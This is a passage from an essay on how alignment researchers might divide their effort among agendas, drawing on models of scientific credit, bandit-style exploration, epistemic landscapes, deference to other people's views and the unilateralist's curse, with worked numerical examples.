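Another way is to assign credit by fame. Suppose the researchers are strictly ranked by fame, and when several succeed at a project, the most famous takes all the credit. A researcher then earns credit only when nobody more famous on the same project has succeeded, so the reward is exactly what the researcher adds to the work of the more famous people. The researchers can therefore choose projects as if they were taking turns in order of fame. They end up with the same 59 to 41 split as the altruists, though all of them are selfish. Sociologists call the tendency of famous scientists to get more than their share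 of credit the Matthew effect, and it normally counts as a defect of science.

This does not justify how scientists actually award credit, because someone would have to find the right bonus for B. Carmon and colleagues note that Kleinberg and Oren's corrections have to be calculated centrally. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) add in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* that in many cases no adjustment of the credit system is flexible enough to produce the best division.

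Bergstrom and colleagues also show that independent choices can have more than one stable outcome when joining a problem has an upfront cost. In their example, Alice is the strongest researcher, Bob is weaker and Carol weaker still. The problem is worth joining for Alice and one other person, but not for all three. If Carol joins before Bob, he stays out, and Alice and Carol take longer to solve it than Alice and Bob would have. Nobody could gain by leaving or joining in either case, though Bergstrom and colleagues consider the pairing with Bob more plausible.

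### Risky projects and neglected ones

Competition for scarce rewards can also make researchers take more risks. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) presents a model in which researchers choose between safer projects and riskier ones that are more valuable if they succeed, and prizes go to the most valuable successes. If everyone else picks projects with a 50% chance of success, a researcher does better by picking one that is slightly riskier and slightly more valuable, because it will beat theirs whenever it succeeds. In a very large field with prizes for a quarter of its members, everyone ends up on projects with a 25% chance of success.

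This does not make the field diverse, since everyone takes the same risk. Researchers choose a mix of projects when they can opt out of that risk. If any success earns an ordinary reward, and the top quarter of places earn twice as much, half the researchers choose projects with a 50% chance of success and the other half choose safe ones.

Risky projects can still be crowded. Gross and Bergstrom describe projects only by their odds and value, so a hundred people who choose risky projects could all be choosing the same one. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, suggest another problem with crowding that the two-agenda example leaves out. Their model of scientists racing to publish, tested on structural biology data, predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who then rush and do lower-quality work.

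### What researchers would have to know

Altruists and credit seekers both need to know how many people work on each agenda and how its chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg call these requirements the distribution assumption and the success function assumption, and think real scientists rarely meet either. Kitcher had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that exact probabilities are an idealization of scientists' everyday sense that a method has too many or too few people working on it.

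That sense can be badly wrong when people see only their neighbors, as it was for the scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations who crowded onto the easier project. The two-agenda example shows how much this can cost. Suppose that each researcher sees a fraction v of the people on each agenda and mistakes them for the whole field. Altruists then stop moving when

0.5 × e^(−vn/20) = 0.2 × e^(−v(100 − n)/20),

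which gives n = 50 + 9.16/v. When v is 1, this is the best division, 59 to 41. When v falls below about 0.18, everyone works on A, because nobody can see that it is full.

| Share of colleagues each person sees | Altruists (A / B) | Field's chance | Credit seekers (A / B) | Field's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 / 41 | 64.8% | 79 / 21 | 62.0% |
| Half | 68 / 32 | 64.3% | 96 / 4 | 53.2% |
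| A quarter | 87 / 13 | 58.9% | 100 / 0 | 49.7% |

Failing to see what others are working on misleads credit seekers far more. On a crowded agenda, a researcher who overlooks half the competitors overestimates their own chance of getting the credit almost twofold. On a nearly empty agenda the mistake hardly matters, because the researcher also underestimates the agenda's chance of success, which offsets the error. So credit seekers greatly overrate A but judge B about right. Muldoon and Weisberg accept Strevens's argument for the priority rule when scientists know everything it requires. With only local knowledge, they similarly expect the rule to worsen crowding, perhaps until nobody works on the project less likely to succeed.

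Researchers could correct for this by treating the colleagues they see as a sample and scaling up to the whole field. In the example, this restores the best division if the sample is representative and everyone knows that the field has 100 people. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that scientists can meet either condition. People talk most to colleagues with similar interests, and conference attendance or society membership is a poor guide to how many people are active in a field.

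Ignorance of the success functions is harder to fix by counting, and its effects are less predictable. When Muldoon and Weisberg gave 500 scientists differing beliefs about how easy the projects were, too many chose the easier one. With only 50 scientists, too many chose the harder one, and about 17% were on the wrong project even when their beliefs differed only slightly. When the scientists had both a narrow view and differing beliefs, the two kinds of error partly cancelled by chance at some distances.

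### How much alignment researchers can see

Alignment researchers probably know the size of their field better than most scientists do, and newcomers can use Arb Research's survey to learn roughly which agendas are large and which are tiny. In the example, that would be enough to avoid the worst mistakes, since altruists who see only half their colleagues lose just half a percentage point.

Researchers know much less about how many people work on each agenda. Arb Research estimates that between 5 and 50 people work on AI control. If AI control behaved like agenda B, the next person to join would add 0.76 percentage points to the field's chance of success with 5 people already there, and 0.08 points with 50. A careful newcomer could therefore misjudge their marginal value by a factor of nearly ten. Counts also miss people outside the known safety organizations, and companies do not publish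 everything their researchers do.

Researchers have very little evidence for estimating the success functions. A chemist can look at how often crystallography has solved similar molecules and how many people it took. Alignment researchers have no comparable record because no agenda has yet solved the problem it was meant to solve, and an agenda's recent papers may be weak evidence of whether it will work on more capable systems. Researchers can still notice whether the last ten people to join an agenda found useful things to do, which is some evidence about its marginal value.

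Better counts of who works on what would be an easy improvement, though people who read the same survey may all respond to it at once. Suppose that 70 people work on A and 30 on B, and 40 newcomers read that B is neglected and all join it. The field ends up split 70 to 70, when the best split is 79 to 61. This overshoot leaves the field only 0.2 percentage points worse off.

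## Do researchers who learn from one another stop exploring too soon?

In the two-agenda example, the odds that each agenda is right stay fixed, but real researchers revise their estimates as results come in. An approach with poor early results loses researchers, and if they all leave, nobody finds out whether those results were bad luck.

This may have happened with stomach ulcers. By 1900 several researchers had seen bacteria in stomachs, and some suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Few doctors took the bacterial hypothesis seriously for the next two decades. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980 and won the 2005 Nobel Prize for showing that it was right.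 How much Palmer's study contributed to the neglect is disputed, since the hypothesis may have had few supporters left by 1954. But doctors who gave it up after reading a large, careful study acted reasonably. They could read the evidence for themselves, so this differed from an information cascade, in which people just copy one another.

### The bandit model

Statisticians call this kind of choice a *bandit problem*, after the "one-armed bandit," or slot machine. *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2010) describes a person who chooses repeatedly among several actions, each with a payoff drawn from an unknown distribution. The person may want the largest total payoff in a limited time, or to settle on the best action eventually. A gambler with two machines can learn about the worse-looking one only by playing it, and loses money by doing so if it really is worse.

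The philosopher Kevin Zollman put groups of simulated scientists in this position, in a simple model in 2007 and a fuller one in 2010. In the simple model, an old approach succeeds in exactly half of all trials, and everybody knows this. A new approach succeeds in either 50.1% or 49.9% of trials, and nobody knows which. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new approach is the better one. Each round then has three steps:

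1. Scientists whose belief is above 0.5 try the new approach 1,000 times. The others try the old one 1,000 times.
2. All of them look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. They update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

These scientists never try an approach they think is worse just to learn about it. If they all move to the old approach, they get no more evidence about the new one and never return to it.

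In the simulations, the new approach is better. Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist sees only the results of two neighbors. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but more often agreed on the worse approach. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six scientists, and the networks with more connections were less reliable on average.

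### How a group gives up on the better approach

A short calculation shows why. Each success with the new approach multiplies a scientist's odds that it is better by 0.501/0.499, and each failure divides them by the same number. A scientist with starting belief q has odds of q/(1 − q), and gives up when failures outnumber successes by enough to bring the odds down to even. Call this number d. For a random walk that goes up with probability 0.501 and down with probability 0.499, the chance of ever falling d steps below the start is (0.499/0.501)^d. That is exactly the factor that brings the odds down to even, so

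chance of giving up on the better approach = (1 − q)/q.

A scientist who starts 60% confident in the better approach has a 67% chance of abandoning it at some point. At 90% confidence the chance is 11%, and at 99% it is 1%.

In a fully connected group, everyone sees the same evidence, so the most confident supporter of the new approach is always the last to leave it. The group drops the approach for good when that person does. If N starting beliefs are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of this is about 1/(N − 1), which is 11% for ten scientists and 1% for a hundred. (The true figures are slightly lower, because scientists who look only after every 1,000 trials miss some of the dips.)

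On a ring, when a scientist gets a run of unlucky results with the new approach, only the scientist's immediate neighbors see them. Others go on using the approach, and their results can lead neighbors who dropped it to try it again.

Stubbornness has a similar effect. In the 2010 model, a scientist's initial opinion of an approach works like an imaginary record of past successes and failures. A scientist who starts with four of each and then sees 450 successes in 1,000 trials lowers their estimate of the success rate from 50% to 45%, while one who starts with 3,500 of each lowers it only to 49.4%. When Zollman gave the scientists records of up to 7,000 successes and failures, fully connected groups did best. The scientists no longer gave up on an approach quickly, and they needed all the evidence they could get to change their minds. But stubborn scientists on a ring often disagreed even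 after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman concluded that a community needs *transient diversity*, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for each to be tested and then gives way to agreement. For example, if antibiotics cure ulcers, a doctor who is still studying stomach acid as the cause thirty years later is wasting effort.

### How often this matters

A difference of 0.1 percentage points between two approaches is tiny. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with other values and found that the ring's advantage often disappeared (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage in success rate was less than two percentage points when the new approach worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5% of the time.

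The better the new approach is, the less often chance makes it look worse in the first round. If five of the ten scientists start on it, they run 5,000 trials between them. At a success rate of 50.1%, the new approach fails more often than it succeeds in 44% of such rounds. At 51% this happens in 8% of them, and at 52.5% in about one in 5,000, so there are almost no misleading first-round results for a ring to keep from spreading.

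Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring also helps less in larger groups and when scientists collect more data in each round. In a group of 100, with the original success rates, fully connected scientists chose the better approach 99.12% of the time, close to what the formula above gives, and scientists on a ring always chose it. But the fully connected groups needed 20 rounds on average and the rings needed 1,977, and few fields would accept a hundredfold delay to remove a risk of less than 1%.

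So sharing fewer results helps mainly when there are few researchers, they have little data and the approaches are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to recommend sharing less when good data are already scarce. They would rather have researchers share everything and be slower to give up on an approach, either because some people keep working on both approaches or because everyone demands more evidence before switching. They also doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble the difficult cases. Their criticism does not extend to the need for transient diversity, which held in all the models they examined.

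There is also some evidence from experiments with people. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews several in which groups searched for good solutions to a problem, and reports that limiting what members could see of each other's work sometimes improved the group's result.

### Leaving the exploration to others

The scientists in Zollman's model are shortsighted, so they don't explore. Farsighted scientists might not explore either, because they can learn from other people's tests without the burden of running their own.

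Suppose ten researchers each produce one unit of useful work a year with an established approach. A new approach has a 10% chance of producing three units a year and otherwise produces nothing. One researcher can find out which for everyone by trying it for a year. That researcher expects to produce 0.3 units in the test year instead of 1, a loss of 0.7. In each later year, knowing the result gains each researcher an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units. If three years remain after the test, the result is worth 0.6 units to the researcher who runs it and 6 to the group. Because 0.6 is less than the 0.7 lost, researchers who count only their own output won't run the test. If five years remain, the result is worth 1 unit to each researcher, so someone working alone would run the test, but each member of the group would rather wait for a colleague to do it.

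Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two actions. One always yields nothing, while the other yields more on average but varies so much that it often looks worse. The scientists usually choose the action with the better record so far, but with some fixed probability they try the other one. When scientists choose this probability for themselves, they explore too little, because they can learn from each other's tests. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that in some situations, science would do better if somebody encouraged unpopular, risky work.

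Whether researchers should share results also depends on how much they explore. In these simulations, scientists who rarely explored did better on a ring, where each saw results from only two neighbors, while those who explored often did better when everyone saw all the results. This supports the advice to keep sharing and maintain variety another way, at least where researchers can be persuaded to explore. Both differences shrank when Rosenstock and colleagues made the better action easier to recognize.

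Real people behave partly as the theory predicts. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people faced a shared bandit problem and behaved in ways consistent with strategic free-riding. The experiment also found "lonely pioneers" and frequent switching, which the benchmark theoretical solution doesn't predict, so some people will apparently explore even when others could do it for them.

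This doesn't necessarily contradict Gross and Bergstrom's model, in which competition makes researchers take more risks because a big success wins them a prize. In a bandit problem, much of the value of a test is information, including evidence that an approach doesn't work, and few prizes reward that. A field could therefore have plenty of people attempting spectacular results and too few checking whether an unfashionable approach deserves another look.

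### Followers and mavericks

Researchers usually have more than two options, and many are variations on one another. Weisberg and Muldoon represent a research topic as a landscape of 10,201 squares. Each square is one way of studying the topic, with its own questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The height of a square represents the importance of what a scientist would discover there. Most of the landscape is flat and worthless, but it has two hills.

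Scientists start at random places on the flat part and see only what is near them. "Controls" ignore other scientists and move uphill when they can. "Followers" prefer squares already visited by others, if those are better than their own. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited.

In the original simulations, mavericks did far better than followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time, in 80 steps on average, whereas ten followers never did. After 1,000 steps, 400 followers had visited only 17% of the squares on the hills. When ten mavericks joined the 400 followers, the group visited 28% in 500 steps. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks were opening up paths for the followers. They suggested that, because being a maverick takes more resources, the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

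*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reported errors in the program. Followers were programmed to move to a visited square that was better than *or equal to* their own, so on flat ground they moved back and forth between the same two squares forever. The controls instead stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. The table compares the original results with those of the corrected program.

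| Type of scientist | Groups of 10 that found both peaks (original) | Groups of 10 that found both peaks (corrected) | Share of the hills visited by 100 scientists after 500 steps (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 74% |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | 23% |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 37% |

With the errors fixed, scientists who ignore their colleagues do best on all these measures. The benefit of mixing types also disappears. Alexander and colleagues separately counted the squares each type visited and found that 100 followers visited 23% of the hills without mavericks and 21% with 50 mavericks. The mixed groups did better only because of what the mavericks themselves explored.

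Variety may still be useful. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that the original model implies everyone should be a maverick because it makes implausible assumptions. In Thoma's landscape model, a community benefits under some conditions from having both scientists who look for new approaches and scientists who work near existing ones. However, people can spread out over many approaches without having different temperaments. Alexander and colleagues modeled scientists who all follow the same rule, watching nearby colleagues and steering away from them. A hundred of these scientists typically found both peaks in 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks.

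Alexander and colleagues also tried more complicated landscapes, in which a scientist makes many yes-or-no choices about theory and technique, and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. When similar combinations of choices had similar values, copying a colleague's improvement saved a lot of time, and in one case scientists needed about 253 steps instead of 995. When the values were random, copying made no real difference, because a change that helped one scientist could easily hurt another who had made different choices. Nobody knows the shape of a real field's landscape in advance, so these models are a poor basis for deciding how many mavericks to hire.

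### Good reasoners and good groups

In the bandit model, fully connected scientists use all the available evidence correctly, but their group is less reliable than one whose members each see only two neighbors' results. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks generalized this in 2011 as the *independence thesis*, which holds that a group can inquire badly even when its members reason well, and can inquire well even when some members, judged individually, reason badly.

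Two cases illustrate the thesis. Suppose a researcher tests both approaches unless a colleague could do it instead. Working alone, this researcher will always learn which is better, but in a group of such researchers, everyone waits for someone else to run the tests. A researcher who always works on one approach will never learn anything about the other, but if a colleague always works on that one, the two together supply the evidence everyone else needs.

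The thesis doesn't specify how often this happens. When approaches differ clearly, careful individuals usually also make a reliable group. But the thesis does imply that a field of sensible people may still explore too little, and that a few dogmatists don't prove the field has failed. A group of only dogmatists would still be a problem, because someone has to change their mind when the evidence comes in.

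In the models, variety can also persist because scientists distrust or ignore certain groups, or interpret evidence in favor of what they already believe. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) compares the mechanisms in this literature and stresses that each can also do harm by keeping a community from agreeing promptly on a theory that works. Zollman adds that some of them are especially likely to leave a community polarized. This is a strong reason to prefer deliberate exploration to bias or distrust, because researchers who explore on purpose still listen to everyone and can stop when they have learned enough, while no one can switch off distrust when it is no longer useful.

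### What carries over to alignment

Evidence about an alignment agenda comes mostly from people who work on it, which matches the most important feature of the bandit model. If everyone leaves after a few discouraging papers, the field loses its main way to find out if leaving was a mistake. Some agendas have fewer than five full-time researchers, so one or two departures could cause this.

Alignment also has some of the features that make inquiry hard in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations. The groups working on particular agendas are often small, and a single study may cover only a few models. No one knows whether the agendas are also close in quality.

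A bigger difference is that Zollman's scientists test the very thing they want to know about, so enough trials will reveal the truth even though the results are noisy. Alignment researchers test their methods on existing systems but want to know how the methods would work on more capable ones. Suppose that a method would succeed 55% of the time on future systems but succeeds only 49% of the time on current ones, while its rival succeeds 50% of the time on both. After 5,000 trials on current systems, there is a 0.92 probability that the better method will have succeeded in fewer than half of them. After 50,000 trials this is practically certain. The error comes from the difference between current and future systems, so neither arranging researchers in a ring nor collecting more of the same data would correct it. The method survives only if somebody has a reason to keep working on it despite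 its results. The opposite error is probably more dangerous, because a method that works well on current systems can attract everyone and then fail on later ones.

The models also use a fixed success rate for each approach. However, an alignment agenda may do badly at first because its tools are primitive, then improve as people work on it. This is another reason for patience, but supporters of a failing agenda can always use it as an excuse. The argument would be more useful if they said in advance which results would persuade them to stop.

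It is hard to tell whether researchers who persist with an approach are being patient or are slow to learn. After Google DeepMind got disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, its team cut back its work on them, while dozens of people elsewhere carried on. This split could be expected whether the field was giving the approach a fair trial or many of its members were too invested to change course.

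Such disagreements are useful only for a limited time. A round in the bandit model has no fixed length, but if it lasted a month, the fully connected group of 100 would settle the question in under two years, and the ring would take about 165 years. Alignment researchers who expect very capable systems within a few years don't have time to slow learning by sharing less. They would gain more from circulating every result, including failures, while a few people keep working on agendas that currently look unpromising.

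## Should a researcher act on their own impression or on an all-things-considered belief?

Researchers who stay with an agenda after most of their colleagues have given up on it usually disagree with people who are as capable and well informed as they are. That disagreement is some evidence that they are wrong. But if everyone gave that evidence full weight when choosing a project, such agendas could lose their last researchers. It helps to ask separately what a researcher should believe about an agenda, what they should tell others, and whether they should work on it.

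### Impressions and beliefs

In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (2021) distinguishes two things people might mean when they say what they think. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe if they set aside the mere fact that others agree or disagree. It can still reflect other people's reasons, as far as the person knows them. An *all-things-considered belief* also treats other people's opinions as evidence, weighted by how much the person trusts their judgment.

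Suppose a researcher reads the main arguments about AI control and thinks AI control has a 60% chance of proving useful, then learns that several experienced people put the chance near 20%. If one of them describes an experiment the researcher hadn't heard of, the researcher's impression should change. If they give no reasons, the impression stays at 60% and only the all-things-considered belief falls, perhaps to 30%.

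Aird recommends keeping track of both one's own impression and one's all-things-considered belief, being willing to report an impression that experts don't share, and making clear which one is being reported. He bases decisions on the all-things-considered belief. For example, his own impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might be more likely than human extinction and deserved more attention. Few people who had studied such risks seemed to agree, so he adjusted his belief somewhat toward their view and let it guide his research and career.

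The idea is older than Aird's post, as he says. According to *Independent impression*, a wiki entry on the concept, Rolf Nelson complained in 2008 that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, suggested the name. The economist Robin Hanson later pointed out that the boundary is blurred, since it is hard to classify something a person vaguely remembers looking up in an encyclopedia. Alignment researchers have the same difficulty, because most of what they know about other people's experiments comes from reading and trusting their papers.

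The advice about reporting is the least controversial part. Suppose one researcher studies an agenda closely and concludes that the odds are 4 to 1 in its favor, and two colleagues report the same odds because they trust her. A newcomer who starts at even odds and treats the three opinions as independent evidence will multiply the odds and arrive at 64 to 1, or 98%, when the evidence supports only 80%. The same mistake can start an information cascade. The colleagues could prevent it by saying whose judgment they rely on. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) recalls that when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave them a chain of arguments. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it.

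Impressions are also worth reporting when the people who have them no longer believe them. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a person who accepts that the experts are probably right, but still finds their own original view compelling because they can't see what is wrong with it. It argues that such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate. This could happen if the person keeps raising an argument that nobody has answered, which someone who simply adopted the experts' view would have no reason to do.

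Some commenters on Aird's post doubted that anyone can keep their impressions separate from their all-things-considered beliefs for long. One suggested that people whose main contribution is their opinions should focus mostly on reasons and partly ignore what others think. Their beliefs would then be a worse guide for their own decisions but more useful to everyone else. Most researchers have to make decisions as well as share opinions, so they can't fully adopt this habit.

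### Why not work on what seems right to you?

A commenter who posts as xccf accepted Aird's distinction but gave three arguments for letting impressions guide research.

First, if all researchers follow their own impressions, they will spread across agendas in a way that reflects the whole range of impressions, which xccf considers a decent first approximation to what the community should believe. If they instead all act on much the same all-things-considered belief, too many may prepare for the most likely scenario.

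The two-agenda example shows how this could happen. Suppose that researchers' impressions vary so much that 30 out of 100 favor agenda B, although A is really 2.5 times as likely to be right. Each of them then moves toward the group's average, which happens to be correct, and works on whichever agenda now seems likelier. (The average here is of the logarithms of the odds.)

| Weight each person gives their own impression | People on A / on B | Field's chance of success |
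|---|---|---|
| All | 70 / 30 | 64.0% |
| Half | 85 / 15 | 59.8% |
| A quarter | 98 / 2 | 51.5% |
| A tenth | 100 / 0 | 49.7% |

Going down the table, the researchers' beliefs get more accurate but the field does worse. The cause is their rule of working on whatever seems more likely. If all 100 people believed the correct odds and joined the agenda where they would add the most, they would split 59 to 41 and the field's chance would be 64.8%. Aird made a general version of this reply, writing that people who act on all-things-considered beliefs need not overweight the most likely scenario if they keep track of their uncertainty and take a portfolio approach.

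xccf answered that they would also have to know where everyone else is working, which is a fair point. Altruists who can see only a quarter of their colleagues, and mistake them for the whole field, reach 58.9%. Researchers who ignore each other and follow their impressions do better than that as long as between 32 and 86 of them favor A. So the argument from the aggregate spread is strongest where nobody knows how the field is divided, and better surveys would weaken it.

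The second argument is that people know their own reasons in more detail than anyone else's. A person who acts on a colleague's view may later learn from talking to that colleague that the action makes little sense even if the view is correct.

 

Research consists of many small choices, and a researcher who chose an approach out of deference may not understand it well enough to make them. For example, someone who works on debate only because a respected colleague favors it may not know which experiments would test its central assumption, and the colleague won't be there to choose them.

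The third argument is that people work harder on something when they can see for themselves how it might help. Aird agreed with both these arguments but thought differences in skill could outweigh them.

In his example, Alice's impression is that project X matters most, and Bob's is that project Y does. They respect each other's judgment, and each is better suited to the other's favorite. Suppose Alice values a unit of work on X at 10 and on Y at 2, and Bob's values are the reverse. In a year, Alice can do one unit of X or two of Y, and Bob can do one unit of Y or two of X. If both follow their impressions, they produce one unit of X and one of Y, which Alice and Bob each value at 12. If they swap projects, they produce two units of X and two of Y, which they each value at 24.

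Alice and Bob both consider the swap an improvement even if neither trusts the other's judgment at all. Without trust, however, they need a bargain, because if Alice switches and Bob doesn't, they produce three units of Y, which Alice values at only 6 in total. If each gives both judgments equal weight, they both value each project at 6 per unit, so Alice prefers two units of Y to one of X whatever Bob does. Aird compares the case to moral trade, in which people with different values each do some of what the other wants.

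He also argued that people should specialize in forming beliefs, as they do in other work, because it would be very inefficient for everyone to reach a well-informed impression on every topic that bears on their career. Another commenter, Michael Plant, gave the example of a patient who would hardly bother to check a doctor's reasoning when prescribed medicine for a minor ailment. A research agenda that will take up five years of someone's life deserves more checking.

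By the end, xccf and Aird were close to agreement, and Aird accepted two rules that xccf had suggested. The first was to defer when there is an incentive to, such as a job on a fashionable project, because whoever created the incentive may have seen a shortage. The second was not to move far toward other people's views if their arguments are unpersuasive. xccf also stressed the difference between people who reject an idea for a good reason one hasn't heard and people who have never thought about it.

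### A plan worth $275 or $455

A commenter on *Ingroup Deference*, a 2023 post by the economist Philip Trammell, raised a more radical objection, that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions. Someone who defies a consensus is more likely to be wrong but achieves more if they are right, and a probability that averages everyone's views reflects only the higher chance of being wrong.

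In the commenter's example, you have a new plan that you think has a 90% chance of earning $1,000. Experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. You trust the experts' view and your own equally. One way to combine them is to average the probabilities, which gives 50%, and the payoffs, which gives $550, and then multiply:

0.5 × $550 = $275.

The other way is to work out what the plan is worth on each view and then average:

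(0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100) / 2 = ($900 + $10) / 2 = $455.

If the alternative is a safe job that pays $300, you would take the job under the first method and try the plan under the second.

The second answer is correct. The two answers differ because probability and payoff are correlated, since you give the plan a better chance than the experts do and also expect a larger payoff. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Your probability is 0.4 above the average and your payoff is $450 above it, and the experts' estimates are below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.4 × $450 = $180, which is the gap between $275 and $455.

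Trammell replied that such correlations are common and are no reason to give up ordinary probabilities. Suppose you see the corner of something sticking out of the ground that may be a treasure chest or a boulder. A chest would be easier to dig up, and only a chest is worth digging up. The value of trying is the probability that it is a chest, times the probability of getting it out if it is, times the value of the treasure. Both probabilities can be all-things-considered.

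The same treatment works for the plan. Give each view a 50% chance of being right. The plan's overall chance of success is still 50%, but a success would be evidence for the optimistic view, which would then be 90% likely to be right. The expected payoff if the plan succeeds is therefore

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910,

and 0.5 × $910 = $455. The first method went wrong by using $550, the average payoff before anyone knows whether the plan works. So the example shows that people can combine opinions badly, but it doesn't show that all-things-considered beliefs are a bad guide to action.

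The warning is still useful for research because people who think an agenda is likely to work often also think it would solve more of the problem. Averaging people's estimates of each separately will make such an agenda look worse than it should.

The error can go the other way too. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Richard Ngo (2022) imagines one worldview that predicts you will probably get into MIT but regret going, and another that predicts you will almost certainly be rejected but would have loved it. With invented numbers, the first might give a 90% chance of a loss of 10, and the second a 5% chance of a gain of 50. Averaging the probabilities and the values separately gives 0.475 × 20, an expected gain of 9.5, whereas averaging the two expected values gives a loss of 3.25. Ngo anticipates the reply that people should combine only the final expected values, but thinks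 that in practice they usually average the separate estimates.

### How much weight to give one's own view

The answer of $455 depends on trusting yourself as much as all the experts together. If you give your own view weight w, the plan is worth $900w + $10(1 − w), which beats the $300 job only if w is above about a third. Doing the arithmetic correctly therefore leaves much of the dispute unresolved. Ngo points out that many people are about as trustworthy as oneself, so a person who averages everyone's views will almost never act on their own opinion. He notes that Gregory Lewis, who defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, accepts this conclusion, but Ngo thinks most people find it hard to believe.

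Ngo proposes combining advice instead of probabilities. A person works out separately what each worldview would recommend, then divides influence among the worldviews according to how useful their advice has been. He thinks a person's own view deserves extra weight because they understand it well enough to apply it in unfamiliar situations. He also distinguishes useful advice from accurate prediction. Someone who dismisses every extreme claim will usually be right, but may miss the one or two that matter most. An overconfident person may still rank the options correctly.

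The proposal has drawbacks, some of which Ngo acknowledges. People have less evidence about how well advice turns out than about whether predictions come true, and this evidence is even scarcer in alignment, where no research agenda has yet solved the problem. A budget is also easier to divide among worldviews than a career is.

One version of the idea works surprisingly well for a field. Ngo describes a parliament in which worldviews cast votes and each policy's chance of being chosen is proportional to its votes. If each of 100 researchers gave A and B votes in proportion to their odds and then drew lots, about 71 would join A and 29 would join B. The field's chance of success would be about 64%, almost the maximum, even though no one had counted how many others joined each agenda. If progress were five times slower, the same division would give 30.5%, against a maximum of 31.6%. Few people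 would choose a career by lot, and some would be assigned agendas they didn't understand. But the result suggests that a field can do well even if its members know little, as long as they don't all pick the favorite.

### When the most enthusiastic person is wrong

If people act on their own impressions, those who back an unpopular agenda will tend to be the ones who overestimate it most. Suppose an agenda has a 1% chance of being right and 100 people estimate that chance, each typically off by a factor of two. The highest estimate will usually be nearly 6%.

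*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) analyzes the dangerous form of this problem, in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

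Suppose an action would do one unit of harm, and each person's estimate of its value has a standard error of one unit. A single person will wrongly think it beneficial 16% of the time. If five people judge independently and any of them can act, at least one will make this mistake 58% of the time, and with twenty people, 97%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give less weight to their own judgment and more to the group's, for instance by discussing the decision first. The bias reverses when everyone has to agree. If an action would do one unit of good but needs the approval of all five people, it will go ahead only 42% of the time.

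Most research bets are not like this, because one person's wasted work can't lose the field more than that work would have achieved elsewhere. Suppose the rest of the field is divided 59 to 41 between A and B, and the enthusiast works on C, the agenda with a 1% chance. The enthusiast expects to add about 0.28 percentage points to the field's chance of success, but really adds 0.05. The same person would have added 0.13 on A or B, so the mistake lowers the field's chance by 0.08 points. An agenda's lone supporter may also know something about it that others don't.

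A research bet can do harm when it affects more than the researcher's own time. Publishing a way to get around safeguards could help people misuse AI, and work meant to make systems safer can also make them more capable. A developer may release a dangerous system because it trusts a method that doesn't work. If several developers could release similar systems, the one that most overestimates its safeguards is likely to go first, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. A commenter on Trammell's post made a similar point: if 99% of pilots think a new way of landing a plane is unreasonable, the possible gain from trying it may be much smaller than the damage if the 99% are right.

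Researchers can often separate the choice of what to study from the riskier choices that come later. For example, someone can follow a hunch for two years and still consult skeptical colleagues before publishing a dangerous result.

### Working on a theory without believing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads, even without believing it. He thought scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but could reasonably pursue a younger one that was making faster progress. For example, Galileo's physics had solved far fewer problems than Aristotle's when people first took it up.

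A researcher can pursue a theory halfheartedly, however, and many researchers argue for their theories as well as test them. Will Fleisher argues in *Rational Endorsement* (2018) that committed advocates are valuable to inquiry, but that widespread disagreement makes it implausible that they should all believe their theories. He calls the attitude they should take *endorsement*. A researcher can rationally endorse a theory partly because doing so helps the community's inquiry, for example by improving its division of labor. Such benefits aren't evidence that the theory is true, so they don't justify believing it.

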